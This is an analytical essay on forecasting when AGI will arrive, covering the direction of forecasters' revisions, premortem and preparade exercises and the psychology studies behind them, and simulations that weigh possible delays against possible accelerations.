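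Judging other people's past revisions this way is much harder. Most people who have published at least two forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most mental work better and more cheaply than people) moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, forecasts generally moved later. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved later, as did the combined forecast on Metaculus, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, while Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Everyone in this group who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The comparison is rough because the forecasters used different definitions of AGI and some changed their own.

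The forecasters' unanimous move in early 2026 is weaker evidence than it seems that they had all been too slow to react. They were responding to much the same news, so their agreement is closer to one observation than to a dozen. People may also be more likely to publish a forecast when they have changed their minds. Over the whole period the forecasts changed direction twice, which a constant bias towards late dates would not produce.

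A run of revisions in the same direction by a single forecaster is only slightly more informative. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would point the same way a quarter of the time, and five in a row about 6% of the time. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates three times: in the spring of 2026, slightly in August and sharply in November. The sharpest move followed a single large surprise. A long run across unrelated pieces of news would be better evidence that the forecaster was reacting slowly.

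### The AI Futures Project's adjustments of August 2026

In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project published both model results and their personal adjustments, so their reasoning is unusually easy to check. Their first milestone was an "automated coder", AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

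Kokotajlo changed the model's result the least. He moved it one month earlier because events had been running at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a pace that would put the automated coder in mid-2027. He also became slightly more confident because predictions of the milestone based on how much AI speeds up programmers, on AI companies' revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete gave almost the same answer.

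He became more confident because the three answers agreed, so he should have become less confident if they had been far apart. It is fair to ask whether he would have. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because he chose the inputs to all three. The group acknowledges that its members may have leaned towards their existing views when choosing inputs, although they tried not to look at the results first.

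Lifland moved his forecast later, partly because the model might contain unknown limitations and mistakes. The reverse adjustment would move the forecast earlier because of unknown mistakes, which sounds odd. Yet an unknown mistake could just as well have made the model predict too late a date, so some further reason is needed for moving the forecast later rather than earlier.

His support comes from his experience with the earlier model behind *AI 2027*, whose details outside critics disputed. He also moved his forecast later then because of unknown problems. The model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than the automated coder, and he gave 2030. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

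That reply has some force, but it rests on one case, and neither date had arrived when he judged it. Some errors the group had already found do support him. The earlier version of the model ignored the time needed to retrain AI systems with new methods, which made very fast progress too likely. It also used an approximation that was starting to make it predict the automated coder too early.

The group also knew of an error in the other direction. The model's typical run requires AI to speed up programmers 32-fold at the milestone, but the group expects the true figure to be a little lower, and Kokotajlo uses 20. In a simple version of the forecast, he starts with a factor of 2 and assumes the part above 1 doubles every five months. Requiring 32 instead of 20 then delays the milestone by three to four months. In November, the much larger surprise was that progress had been faster than the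 model predicted. Unknown errors still justify more uncertainty, but they now look like a weaker reason for moving the date back than they did in August.

Lifland's other reason for moving later is open to dispute but easier to defend, because it concerns a particular assumption and he considered how that assumption could be wrong in either direction. The model assumes that progress in training data keeps pace with progress in methods. Lifland thought data could be a bigger or smaller obstacle than the model assumes, and guessed that modelling it would lengthen the forecast a little, at least where artificial data is hard to rely on.

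Halstead thought the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80%. He listed reasons for an earlier date, including promising results on AI's research judgement and higher expected spending on computing. He weighed these against a possible bottleneck in making AI systems reliable and well aligned, and "other unknown unknowns", which he thought should move the median later. As with Lifland, the unknowns justify a less certain forecast but not a later one.

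Both men also shortened the stage between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland sped this stage up because AI could help design and manufacture computer hardware, and because automation would spread through the wider economy. Halstead capped its length at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. He also gave a 25% chance that unknown steps would make it last at least six months, which rules out the fastest outcomes in those cases. A forecast for the later milestone therefore includes adjustments towards both earlier and later dates.

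### Shifting a forecast or widening it

If a model's unknown errors are as likely to make it too fast as too slow, they should widen the forecast without moving its median. In the example baseline, the logarithm of the waiting time has a spread of 0.94. Suppose the forecaster adds an independent error with a spread of 0.5, so that the true wait will typically differ from the model's by a factor of up to about 1.65 in either direction. The squares of independent spreads add, so the combined spread is √(0.94² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.06. The table compares this wider forecast with one that moves the median a year later and stretches every wait in proportion.

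| Forecast | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Chance before 2028 | Chance before 2030 | Chance of 2040 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.5 years | 5 years | 16.7 years | 4% | 29% | 15% |
| Wider | 1.3 years | 5 years | 19.5 years | 7% | 32% | 18% |
| One year later | 1.8 years | 6 years | 20.0 years | 3% | 23% | 21% |

The two adjusted forecasts have nearly the same late end but different early ends, because widening the forecast makes arrival before 2028 more likely and shifting it later makes that less likely. Anyone who shifts the whole forecast later to account for unknown errors in the model is treating those possible errors as a reason to lower the chance of an early surprise.

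Widening the distribution can still feel like a delay. In the example, the median wait stays at 5 years but the average rises from 7.8 to 8.8, because a lognormal can stretch much further on the late side than the early side. A forecaster who thinks in averages may therefore report that unknown errors make AI arrive later, and would be right about the average.

Halstead's adjustment looks more like widening than his description suggests. Both of his dates fall after the model's median, where widening lowers the probability of arrival just as shifting does. In a lognormal forecast, 90% lies 1.28 standard deviations above the median and 80% lies 0.84 above it. Widening enough to cut 90% to 80% therefore shrinks these distances to about two-thirds of their original size, which takes 70% to about 63%. Halstead chose 60%, but his numbers are round, so most of his adjustment could be widening,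 with at most a small shift. His probability of an automated coder by some date before the median would settle whether he mainly widened the forecast, because widening would raise that probability and shifting would lower it.

### Reasons that pass the test

Some adjustments should go in only one direction. The clearest case is correcting a baseline that intentionally leaves something out, as the AI Futures Project's August forecasts left out any deliberate slowdown. The size of the correction is less clear for the group's older forecasts, because some members had assumed no slowdown while the published materials implied that they had allowed for one.

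Adjusting for a specific omission with a known effect also passes the reversal test. A model's dates will be too early if it skips a step that has to happen before the next one can start, and too late if it ignores AI's contribution to making better chips. The forecaster can name the missing part and estimate the time it adds or saves, which nobody can do for unknown unknowns.

A record of past errors can also justify adjusting in a particular direction if the errors come from the same method, have several separate causes and remain uncorrected. Lifland's single good experience with an older model doesn't meet these conditions, and neither would a single bad month for a model that had been too slow.

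A forecast can have a long late tail without an equally long early one. This asymmetry is a good reason to change a forecast that gives equal distances on either side of the median, such as "2032, plus or minus four years". But the lognormal baseline already has the long late tail, so a forecaster who moves it later for this reason would be counting the asymmetry twice.

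## Imagining that AI arrived late, then that it arrived early

A reversal test only works on reasons the forecaster already has. Someone who has never thought of a ten-year limit on training, or of a much cheaper way to train, can't reverse either one. Premortems and preparades help find these missing reasons, because the forecaster has to imagine that AI arrived late or early and explain why.

### From failed projects to surprising dates

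The premortem began as an exercise for project teams. Klein (2007) argues in *Performing a Project Premortem* that projects often fail because people who know a plan's weaknesses are reluctant to speak up during planning. To draw out these weaknesses, the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has a full list. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

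In an ordinary review, team members say what might go wrong, but anyone who raises a serious problem risks looking disloyal. A premortem makes finding such problems the task. Klein describes a premortem on software for planning military air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

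The preparade is the same exercise for good outcomes. In *The WRAP process*, a one-page guide to making decisions, Heath and Heath (2013) recommend it alongside the premortem because people are too sure they know how the future will unfold. For example, a company might imagine that its new product has sold out everywhere and ask whether its factory could keep up. Klein's training course, *The Power of Pre-mortems* from ShadowBox Training, now includes a variation called the Success Scan.

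A timeline forecaster usually has no project to improve, so the exercise produces a revised forecast instead of a better plan. "Failure" and "success" are also awkward words here, since someone who fears advanced AI may see its early arrival as the failure. Giving a date and stating whether AI has reached the milestone by then is simpler.

The two dates should be equally surprising, which dates equally far from the median may not be. In the example baseline, with its median of January 2032, there is a 27% chance that AI has not reached the milestone by January 2036, four years late, but only a 4% chance that it has by January 2028, four years early. A forecaster using those dates would be comparing an ordinary delay with a very rare acceleration. Using the 10% and 90% quantiles, mid-2028 and September 2043, gives the early and late outcomes a 10% chance each.

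A forecaster who gives a 10% chance that AI never arrives has no 90% quantile, but can use the 15% and 85% quantiles instead. If the example baseline describes the other 90%, AI arrives in January 2029 in the early story and in spring 2049 in the late one.

### The exercise in order

1. Record the baseline quantiles and the exact wording of the questions.
2. Toss a coin to decide which prompt comes first.
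3. For the early prompt, read "It is mid-2028 and it has happened." Spend ten minutes alone writing how it happened, and finish with three reasons.
4. For the late prompt, read "It is late 2043 and it has not." Spend another ten minutes and give three reasons again.
5. Make sure that at least one reason under each prompt is a mistake in the baseline, rather than an outside event such as a war.
6. Mark which reasons the baseline already allows for.
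7. Answer the original quantile questions again, in the original order.

The fixed time and the coin toss are there because people don't naturally put equal effort into the two stories. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) found, in experiments on predicting when a task will be finished, that participants wrote more words for whichever scenario came first and more for negative scenarios.

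Forecasters should also tell both stories in the same direction, either forwards from today or backwards from the given date. In four experiments by Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (*Backward planning*, 2016), people who planned a task from its last step to its first predicted later completion dates than people who planned forwards. They also seemed to pay more attention to obstacles and interruptions. If a forecaster tells only the early story backwards, they might include more obstacles in it, and the story might lose much of its effect.

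In a group, half the members can start with the early prompt and half with the late one. They read out their reasons in turn, as in Klein's procedure, but keep their dates private until everyone has written a revised forecast. Because the exercise requires everyone to describe an early arrival, a member who would feel foolish arguing for 2028 in a meeting can do so freely.

### One forecaster's sheet

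In this invented example, the forecaster from the running example tosses the coin and starts with the early prompt.

| Prompt | Reason | Already in the baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028, it has happened | AI systems did most of the work of designing their successors | Yes |
| Mid-2028, it has happened | A new training method let AI learn a job from a few weeks of recorded work | No |
| Mid-2028, it has happened | Baseline mistake: AI already had the ability in 2027 and lacked only access to companies' files and tools | No |
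| Late 2043, it has not | Computing power became too expensive to keep expanding | Yes |
| Late 2043, it has not | After an accident, governments kept strict limits on training for over a decade | No |
| Late 2043, it has not | Baseline mistake: AI did short tasks well but kept failing on projects that last months | No |

Each prompt has produced two new reasons, but the forecaster doesn't find them equally convincing. The explanation about files and tools is hard to dismiss because it could already be true. The late reasons require more to go wrong. Rival governments would have to keep an agreement for over a decade, or a problem with long projects would have to remain unsolved after more than 16 years of attempts.

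The forecaster moves the 10% quantile from mid-2028 to March 2028, the median from January 2032 to July 2031, and the 90% quantile from September 2043 to January 2044. The new dates correspond to waiting times of 1.2, 4.5 and 17 years. A lognormal with a median of 4.5 years and a spread of 1.03 fits all three. The chance of arrival by mid-2028 rises from 10% to 14%, and the chance of arrival before 2030 rises from 29% to 35%. The chance of arrival after September 2043 stays at about 10%.

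If the forecaster had done only the premortem, the sheet would have had two new reasons for a later date and none for an earlier one, and the median would probably have moved later or stayed the same. With both prompts, the forecaster looks equally for reasons in each direction, even though the resulting adjustment favors one.

### Effects on reasons and confidence

Klein's article cites one experiment in support of the premortem, which Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989. According to *The premortem*, a short review of research on the technique, people who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. The experiment therefore supports saying "it has happened" instead of "it might happen", but not Klein's claim that imagining an event had already occurred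 improved people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%.

Even the larger number of reasons may depend on which method is used for comparison. *Improving Planning*, a 2017 master's thesis with 72 participants, compared a premortem with imagining the worst case and found no significant difference in how many reasons people gave.

Gallop and colleagues did look at quality in 2016, with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to give a torpedo a new type of fuse. Some teams used a premortem and others brainstormed. A panel of senior academics then scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. *The premortem* reports that the premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both. They were also better at naming the rare, serious risks that people had missed in the real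 project behind the scenario. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation, likewise found the premortem better than brainstorming in three hypothesis tests.

This is the best evidence that a premortem can turn up reasons that matter. But every team worked on the same historical case, and a timeline forecaster has to judge how likely each risk is, which is harder than naming it.

Other trials measured confidence in a plan. In 2010 Veinott and colleagues had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to *The premortem*, imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the group that had imagined failure. A project team can be more confident after improving its plan, but an AI timeline forecaster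 can only ask whether someone else is likely to remove the obstacle.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott also tested imagined success in *Premortem*. They gave 53 students a university's plan for a possible security breach, in which everyone had five days to change their email password or lose access to the network. Some students imagined that the plan had completely failed, others that it had completely succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure differed from the control group in how much their confidence changed. Perhaps people who read a plan already assume that it will work, so imagining success adds little. Forecasters don't already expect an arrival date that they give only a 10% chance, so a preparade may have more effect on a timeline.

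In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and doing it in a group. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference, but a forecaster working alone has no particular reason to skip the premortem.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) is the largest comparison of premortems with preparades. Across three preregistered studies and a pilot, 2,345 participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Depending on the study, they imagined a bad outcome, a good outcome, or an outcome not described as either, or they did no exercise. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with the preparade.

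But Gandhi and colleagues also found that people who imagined failure were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, than their own skill or effort. The exercises made no detectable difference to whether people acted to improve their results, such as by doing research or updating a prediction, so a premortem can make people less confident without leading them to act.

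AI forecasters could make excuses in the same way. If AI hasn't arrived by late 2043, a war or a new law is a more comfortable explanation than a bad model, so the exercise requires forecasters to name a mistake in their baseline under each prompt. Nobody seems to have tested this requirement, but it takes little effort and could reveal problems that a list of outside events would miss.

None of these results shows how a timeline forecast would change. Someone who loses confidence in a plan thinks it is less likely to succeed, but a forecaster who loses confidence in a median of January 2032 could move it later, move it earlier, or keep it and widen the distribution.

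### Predicting your own work and other people's

The five experiments by Newby-Clark and colleagues are closer to a timeline exercise. Participants predicted when someone would finish a task, and the researchers later found out when that person finished.

In the first experiment, students chose an assignment due within three weeks and wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario for completing it. They gave the finishing date that the scenario implied, then the date they really expected. The worst-case scenarios contained almost six problems each, while the realistic ones contained about one problem for every two scenarios. On average, the worst-case scenarios implied finishing 0.74 days after the deadline, but their writers expected to finish 1.37 days before it. The three groups' final predictions did not differ significantly. Across all groups, the students expected to be 1.35 days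 early but finished almost exactly at the deadline.

The students may have ignored the worst cases because they seemed far-fetched. In the second experiment, 107 students therefore wrote three scenarios each, with instructions only to make each one different from those before, not to be pessimistic. The later scenarios were still more pessimistic, but only the first was clearly related to the final prediction. The third scenarios would have been more accurate on average. They implied finishing 0.94 days early, and the students actually finished 0.98 days early, while their final predictions averaged 1.79 days early.

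The third experiment came closest to pairing a premortem with a preparade. Some students wrote a best case and then a worst case, others wrote them in the reverse order, and a control group wrote nothing. Neither the final predictions nor their accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Overall, the students expected to finish 1.83 days early and finished 0.70 days early.

In the fourth experiment, Newby-Clark and colleagues had 98 Canadian students write a scenario in which they posted their tax return on 2 April, four weeks early, or on the deadline of 30 April. Half had to make the scenario plausible and half implausible. All the students then predicted when they would really post it. In the fifth experiment, another 98 students each read one of these scenarios and predicted when its writer would finish. They also saw the writer's instructions, so they knew that the researchers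 had chosen the date.

| Scenario | Days before the deadline, predicted by the writer | Days before the deadline, predicted by an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Early, plausible | 19.5 | 24.3 |
| Early, implausible | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| Late, implausible | 15.8 | 9.3 |
| Late, plausible | 14.0 | 3.5 |

Plausibility affected the writers' predictions only when the scenario was optimistic. Averaged over the two levels of plausibility, their predictions differed by less than a day between optimistic and pessimistic scenarios. The observers' predictions differed by 15 days, from 21.55 days before the deadline after an optimistic scenario to 6.41 days before it after a pessimistic one.

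The scenarios shifted the observers' predictions too far. Newby-Clark and colleagues could check the predictions for the 54 writers whose completion dates they obtained. Observers who read an optimistic scenario predicted that their writers would finish 20.4 days before the deadline, but the writers finished 10.9 days before it. Observers who read a pessimistic scenario predicted 6.1 days, but their writers finished 13.4 days before it. The errors nearly cancelled across the two groups, as the average prediction was 13.2 days and the actual average was 12.1.

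Newby-Clark and colleagues think the writers ignored the bad scenarios because they wanted to finish early and believed they could overcome any obstacle, for instance by borrowing a friend's computer if their own failed. The comparison isn't perfect, because the observers also knew less about the writers' circumstances and read a scenario instead of writing one. Still, the gap between the two groups is large enough to matter when designing a forecasting exercise.

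### Which group AI forecasters resemble

Most AI forecasters are more like the observers, because they can't make AI arrive on a particular date and don't have to finish the work themselves. A premortem alone could therefore push their forecasts too late, and a preparade alone could push them too early. Doing both might make the two effects cancel, as the errors did across the two groups of observers. But Newby-Clark and colleagues never gave one observer both scenarios, so it is only a guess that the effects would cancel within one person's forecast.

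Many forecasters do have a stake in the answer. Some have published a date and would like to be right, while others hope or fear that AI will come soon. Two older studies suggest that imagined outcomes influence people even when they have a stake. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had students imagine that Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won the 1976 presidential election. Imagining a candidate's win made it seem more likely, even to students who did not support him. In Hoch's 1985 study, as Newby-Clark and colleagues describe it, students' expectations for their own job searches changed after they explained why the search might go well, badly, or either way.

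Voters and job seekers have much less control over the result than someone writing an essay, and Newby-Clark and colleagues suggest this is why imagined outcomes affected them. By the same reasoning, an outside forecaster who badly wants AI to arrive early could still predict a later date after a premortem.

People who work at AI companies have more in common with the students predicting their own assignments, especially when the question is about their company's next model. They have plans and targets, and some power to remove obstacles. They may read "It is late 2043 and it has not" and imagine how their team would have solved each problem. In Todd's comparison of forecasts with recent progress, company leaders had expected faster progress than occurred, which fits this pattern, but the error was small.

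The resemblance is weaker for an industry-wide milestone such as AI being able to do any remote job. One employee has little influence over rival companies, chip supply or the law, and some employees would prefer AI to arrive later. The students also had deadlines, which hardly any of them predicted missing. AI milestones have no deadline, and Newby-Clark and colleagues note that people might take gloomy scenarios more seriously without one.

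It may help company staff to do the exercise for a rival company first, then forecast their own company's date and explain any difference. Wiese and colleagues mention research in which people may have been more willing to consider obstacles when they imagined a task as an outside observer would.

So pairing the stories is safer whichever group forecasters resemble. If they react like the observers, the second story limits how much the first biases them. If they react like the students predicting their own work, neither story will change their forecasts much, and the main drawback is that pairing takes ten more minutes.

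Forecasters should write the stories themselves. Newby-Clark and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that considering several scenarios lowered people's confidence when they wrote the scenarios themselves, as in Schoemaker's 1993 study, but raised it when researchers supplied them. A group that reads a published scenario such as *AI 2027* before forecasting may therefore become more certain. The effects on accuracy were mixed, and Schoemaker found no effect.

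Pairing also leaves one bias in place. Carroll found that imagining an outcome made it seem more likely, so imagining both early and late arrival could make both seem more likely. Support theory, an account of how descriptions affect probability judgements, also predicts that people will judge an event more probable when the ways it could happen are spelled out. A wider forecast after the exercise is therefore not proof that the forecaster has discovered more uncertainty.

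### How many reasons to ask for

Klein tells project teams to write down every reason they can think of. This makes sense for a team that wants to miss nothing, but it could backfire for a forecaster. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily reasons come to mind, so a long search can make an outcome seem less likely.

Sanna and Schwarz, in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, tested this with 227 psychology students who had an exam coming up. Some were asked to list 3 or 12 things that might lead them to do well, others were asked for 3 or 12 that might lead them to do badly, and a control group listed nothing. Students found it easy to list 3 but hard to list 12, and those asked for 12 managed about 10 on average.

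Four weeks before the exam, the control group rated their chance of success at 8.2 on an 11-point scale. Students who had listed three reasons for failure gave 6.9, but those who had listed twelve reasons for success gave only 7.0. They seem to have concluded that success was less likely because they found it so hard to think of twelve reasons.

The students' predictions about their studying followed the same pattern. Sanna and Schwarz averaged the number of days before the exam that students expected to finish studying and the number of days they expected to spend studying.

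| What students listed four weeks before the exam | Predicted average (days) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 |
| 3 reasons for success | 4.7 |
| 12 reasons for failure | 4.5 |
| 3 reasons for failure | 1.1 |
| 12 reasons for success | 1.4 |

Other students, asked just before the exam what they had actually done, reported an average of 0.3 days. Three reasons for failure therefore brought predictions much closer to what happened, while twelve did not help.

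This result also complicates the finding by Newby-Clark and colleagues, because these students did respond to possible failure when predicting their own work. Perhaps a short, easy list is more persuasive than a detailed story in which everything goes wrong. The experiments differed in several other ways, so this is only one possible explanation. The result is a good reason to end each story with a few short reasons, and to give the late prompt to company staff even if they seem likely to ignore it.

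For AI timelines, the danger is greatest on whichever side the forecaster finds harder to imagine. Suppose someone can easily think of wars, laws and technical obstacles, but has rarely thought about how AI could arrive early. If they are asked for twelve reasons why AI arrived by mid-2028 and run out after five, they may decide that early arrival is even less likely than they thought. A preparade meant to correct a one-sided adjustment would then have made the adjustment more one-sided. A premortem could fail in the same way for someone who thinks mainly about breakthroughs.

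Three reasons per prompt is a sensible starting point, although Sanna and Schwarz chose that number for students thinking about an exam. An expert on AI might easily list eight, while a newcomer might struggle with three. The number needs to be the same for both prompts and comfortable for the harder one. Forecasters can also rate how difficult each list was to write, as the students did. If the early list was much harder and the forecast then moved later, they should check whether any of the reasons supports the change.

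A group can collect a long list without asking anyone for twelve reasons. Ten people who each give three reasons per prompt will produce 30 for early arrival and 30 for late arrival, with many duplicates. Members should write their revised forecasts before trying to extend the list, so that running out of ideas doesn't affect their dates.

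## Listing possible delays and accelerations and computing their effect

After the premortem and preparade, the forecaster in the running example intuitively moved the median from January 2032 to July 2031. A shock list makes more of that judgement explicit. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the result depends on what is on the list. A list with more delays than accelerations, or the reverse, will move the forecast even if every item is reasonable.

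### From private lists to a simulation

1. Each forecaster privately writes down up to three delays and three accelerations. (Asking for many more can make an outcome seem less likely, because people run out of ideas.)
2. One person merges the duplicates. "War over Taiwan" and "loss of the main chip factories" are a single shock if the factories would only stop because of the war.
3. The same person rewrites the items so that both sides have the same level of detail. If the delays include separate entries for American, European and Chinese laws, the accelerations need more than "a breakthrough".
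4. The group removes everything that the baseline already contains.
5. Each forecaster, again in private, gives every shock a probability of occurring before AI arrives and a size in months if it does occur. The group uses the median answers.
6. The group notes which shocks would make others more or less likely.
7. Someone runs the simulation.

Step 4 is the hardest because a trend includes more than people tend to notice. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the past decade's growth into three parts. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Multiplied together, these give about 11-fold annual growth in effective computing power, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Most of the gain in efficiency came from many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs.

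A baseline that extends this trend therefore already assumes that algorithms will keep improving steadily. Adding "researchers find better algorithms" to the accelerations would count that improvement twice, so only a gain well above the usual 3-fold belongs on the list. Delays can also be counted twice. The decade included the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted chip supply chains, so the trend already reflects one pandemic of that severity.

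Double counting can also occur when the baseline comes from judgement. The example forecaster already allowed for AI designing its own successors in the 10% quantile and for unaffordable computing power in the 90% quantile, so neither should go on the list.

The same growth rates help estimate the size of each delay or acceleration. If effective computing power grows 11-fold a year, a one-time tenfold cut in the computing power needed brings the milestone forward by about 11 months. A year without growth in hardware spending leaves effective computing power 2.5 times lower than it would have been, which is a delay of about four and a half months. These conversions assume that the milestone depends only on effective computing power, so they are best used to question a guess. For instance, someone who expects a two-year delay from weak investment alone is assuming that spending won't grow for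 more than five years.

A group that is short of ideas can borrow from Genewein and colleagues, who consider both accelerations and delays. They describe four ways that AI could progress beyond human level: larger scale, a new approach to building AI, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI. They also discuss what could slow each one. Their milestone is later, but many of the same shocks apply to earlier milestones. They point out that the four routes could run in parallel, so an obstacle that blocks one route for two years may delay AI by much less if another stays open.

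### Six shocks

In this invented example, a group has merged its lists into three delays and three accelerations.

| Shock | Probability | Size if it happens | Probability × size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A war cuts off the supply of advanced chips | 15% | 24 months later | 3.6 months later |
| A licensing law makes developers wait before large training runs | 20% | 12 months later | 2.4 months later |
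| Electricity shortages hold up new data centres | 25% | 10 months later | 2.5 months later |
| A new training method lets AI learn from far less data | 20% | 15 months earlier | 3.0 months earlier |
| A government pools chips and researchers in one programme | 10% | 10 months earlier | 1.0 month earlier |
| A second large supplier makes advanced chips much cheaper | 30% | 12 months earlier | 3.6 months earlier |

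Together, the delays move the forecast an expected 8.5 months later and the accelerations move it 7.6 months earlier, for a net shift of 0.9 months later. If the group had listed only delays, the forecast would have moved more than nine times as far.

If the shocks are independent, the chance of no delay is 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 51%, and the chance of no acceleration is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 50.4%. The chance that none of the six shocks happens is about 26%, so the future will probably depart from the baseline even though the net effect is small. Adding up the months in every combination gives a 34% chance of a net delay, a 37% chance of a net acceleration and a 30% chance that nothing happens or the shocks cancel exactly. A net acceleration is slightly more likely than a net delay, but the average is slightly later because the largest shock, the two-year war, is a delay.

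### Why the median needs a simulation

The 0.9 months is the list's effect on the mean arrival date, and the median may move by a different amount because medians don't generally add the way means do. Suppose the baseline were certain that AI would arrive in January 2032, and the only possible shock were a 20% chance of a 12-month delay. The mean would move 2.4 months later, but the median would stay in January 2032 because there is an 80% chance of no delay.

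A simulation produces the whole distribution. The computer draws a waiting time from the baseline, randomly selects which shocks happen, adjusts the waiting time, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The forecaster then sorts the results and reads off the median and other quantiles.

The adjustment must not subtract more time than remains before AI would otherwise arrive. In 7% of the futures in the example baseline, AI arrives within 15 months even without any shocks, so a new training method can't bring those arrivals forward by 15 months. Subtracting 15 months anyway would put AI's arrival before 1 January 2027 in about 2% of the simulated futures. The limit also depends on when the shock occurs. If AI would otherwise arrive in January 2032 and researchers discover the training method in January 2031, the method can save at most 12 months.

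The simplest solution is to convert each delay or acceleration into a factor, using the median wait of 60 months. A 24-month delay becomes 84/60 = 1.4, and a 15-month acceleration becomes 45/60 = 0.75. The simulation multiplies each wait by the factors for the shocks that happen, so no wait can fall below zero. The table compares this method with adding and subtracting months directly, where any arrival before the starting date counts as immediate.

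| Forecast | Median | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | January 2032 | 29% |
| Delays only, as proportions | September 2032 | 25% |
| Accelerations only, as proportions | May 2031 | 35% |
| All six shocks, as proportions | December 2031 | 30% |
| All six shocks, in plain months | March 2032 | 28% |

With all six shocks, the average date moves about a month later under either method. But the median moves about a month earlier with proportions and two and a half months later with plain months. The medians differ because a fixed number of months is a larger share of a short wait than of a long one. A forecaster shouldn't give much weight to the direction of such a small change. The direction matters more for the one-sided lists, each of which moves the median by about eight months.

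The simulation above keeps each shock's probability fixed however long AI takes to arrive, but a war has more time to break out before a late arrival than before an early one. At a constant yearly risk, a shock with a 20% chance of happening within five years has a 6.5% chance within 1.5 years and a 53% chance within 16.7 years. Using yearly risks would leave the early end of the forecast almost unchanged and apply more shocks, both delays and accelerations, to the late end.

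Shocks may also depend on each other. For example, a war might raise the chance of a government programme from 10% to 40%. To keep the overall chance at 10%, the simulation must then set the chance without a war to about 5%. The expected effect in plain months stays at 0.9, but an acceleration now often offsets part of the longest delay, which shrinks the late tail. Delays that tend to happen together make the late tail larger. If every war brought a licensing law, the chance of both would be 15% instead of 3%, while the chance of avoiding all three delays would rise from 51% to 60%.

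### A list with only derailments

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included five shocks, all derailments, in their 0.4% estimate for transformative AI by 2043. They also estimated the chance of avoiding each one for 2100.

| Derailment | Chance of avoiding it, 2043 | Chance of avoiding it, 2100 | Main reasons for the 2043 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | 90% | People will fear for their jobs and security, so governments will act |
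| Delay that AI causes or advises | 90% | 95% | Early advanced AI may warn people to slow down |
| War | 70% | 90% | A 40% chance of a severe war, with a 75% chance that it delays AI past the deadline |
| Pandemics | 90% | 95% | A 5% chance of a long enough delay from a natural pandemic, and 5% from an engineered one |
| Severe depression | 95% | 98% | A 10% chance of a depression, half of which would delay AI past the deadline |
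| All five | 38% | 72% | |

The 38% product for 2043 implies a 62% chance that a derailment prevents AI from arriving by then in a world otherwise on course. Adding five more derailments, each with a 95% chance of being avoided, would cut the product to 29%, and adding derailments to the list could never raise it.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took some care over the individual numbers. For war, they began with a superforecaster group's estimate of a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years, which becomes 36% over 15 years if the risk stays constant. Other forecasts put the chance of a war between great powers by the 2040s at roughly 20–45%. They leaned towards lower figures, then raised their estimate to 40% because a country close to transformative AI would frighten its rivals.

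The probabilities are also for a war or depression that delays transformative AI past the deadline, which is less likely than a war or depression alone. The chances of escaping such a delay are therefore higher for 2100, when there would be decades to recover. This dependence on the deadline also makes the probabilities hard to reuse for other timelines. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect transformative AI, if it comes by 2043, to come near the end of the period, so even a short delay could push it past the deadline. They advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to use substantially lower derailment risks. A list that gives the size of each shock in months avoids this problem, because the same war can have the same size whatever the deadline.

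Critics pointed out that the earlier factors in the calculation assume the world has massively expanded chip production, yet much of the war risk comes from today's concentration of chip factories in Taiwan. If production has expanded that much, an invasion might do less damage. One of the two forecasters accepted that the war estimate might rely too heavily on where factories are now.

A more important criticism was that the calculation leaves out events that could put AI back on course. An international race could increase funding, for example, or an early and expensive AI system could make key scientific discoveries. Including them requires a second term:

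P(AI by 2043) = P(on course) × P(no derailment) + P(not on course) × P(rescue)

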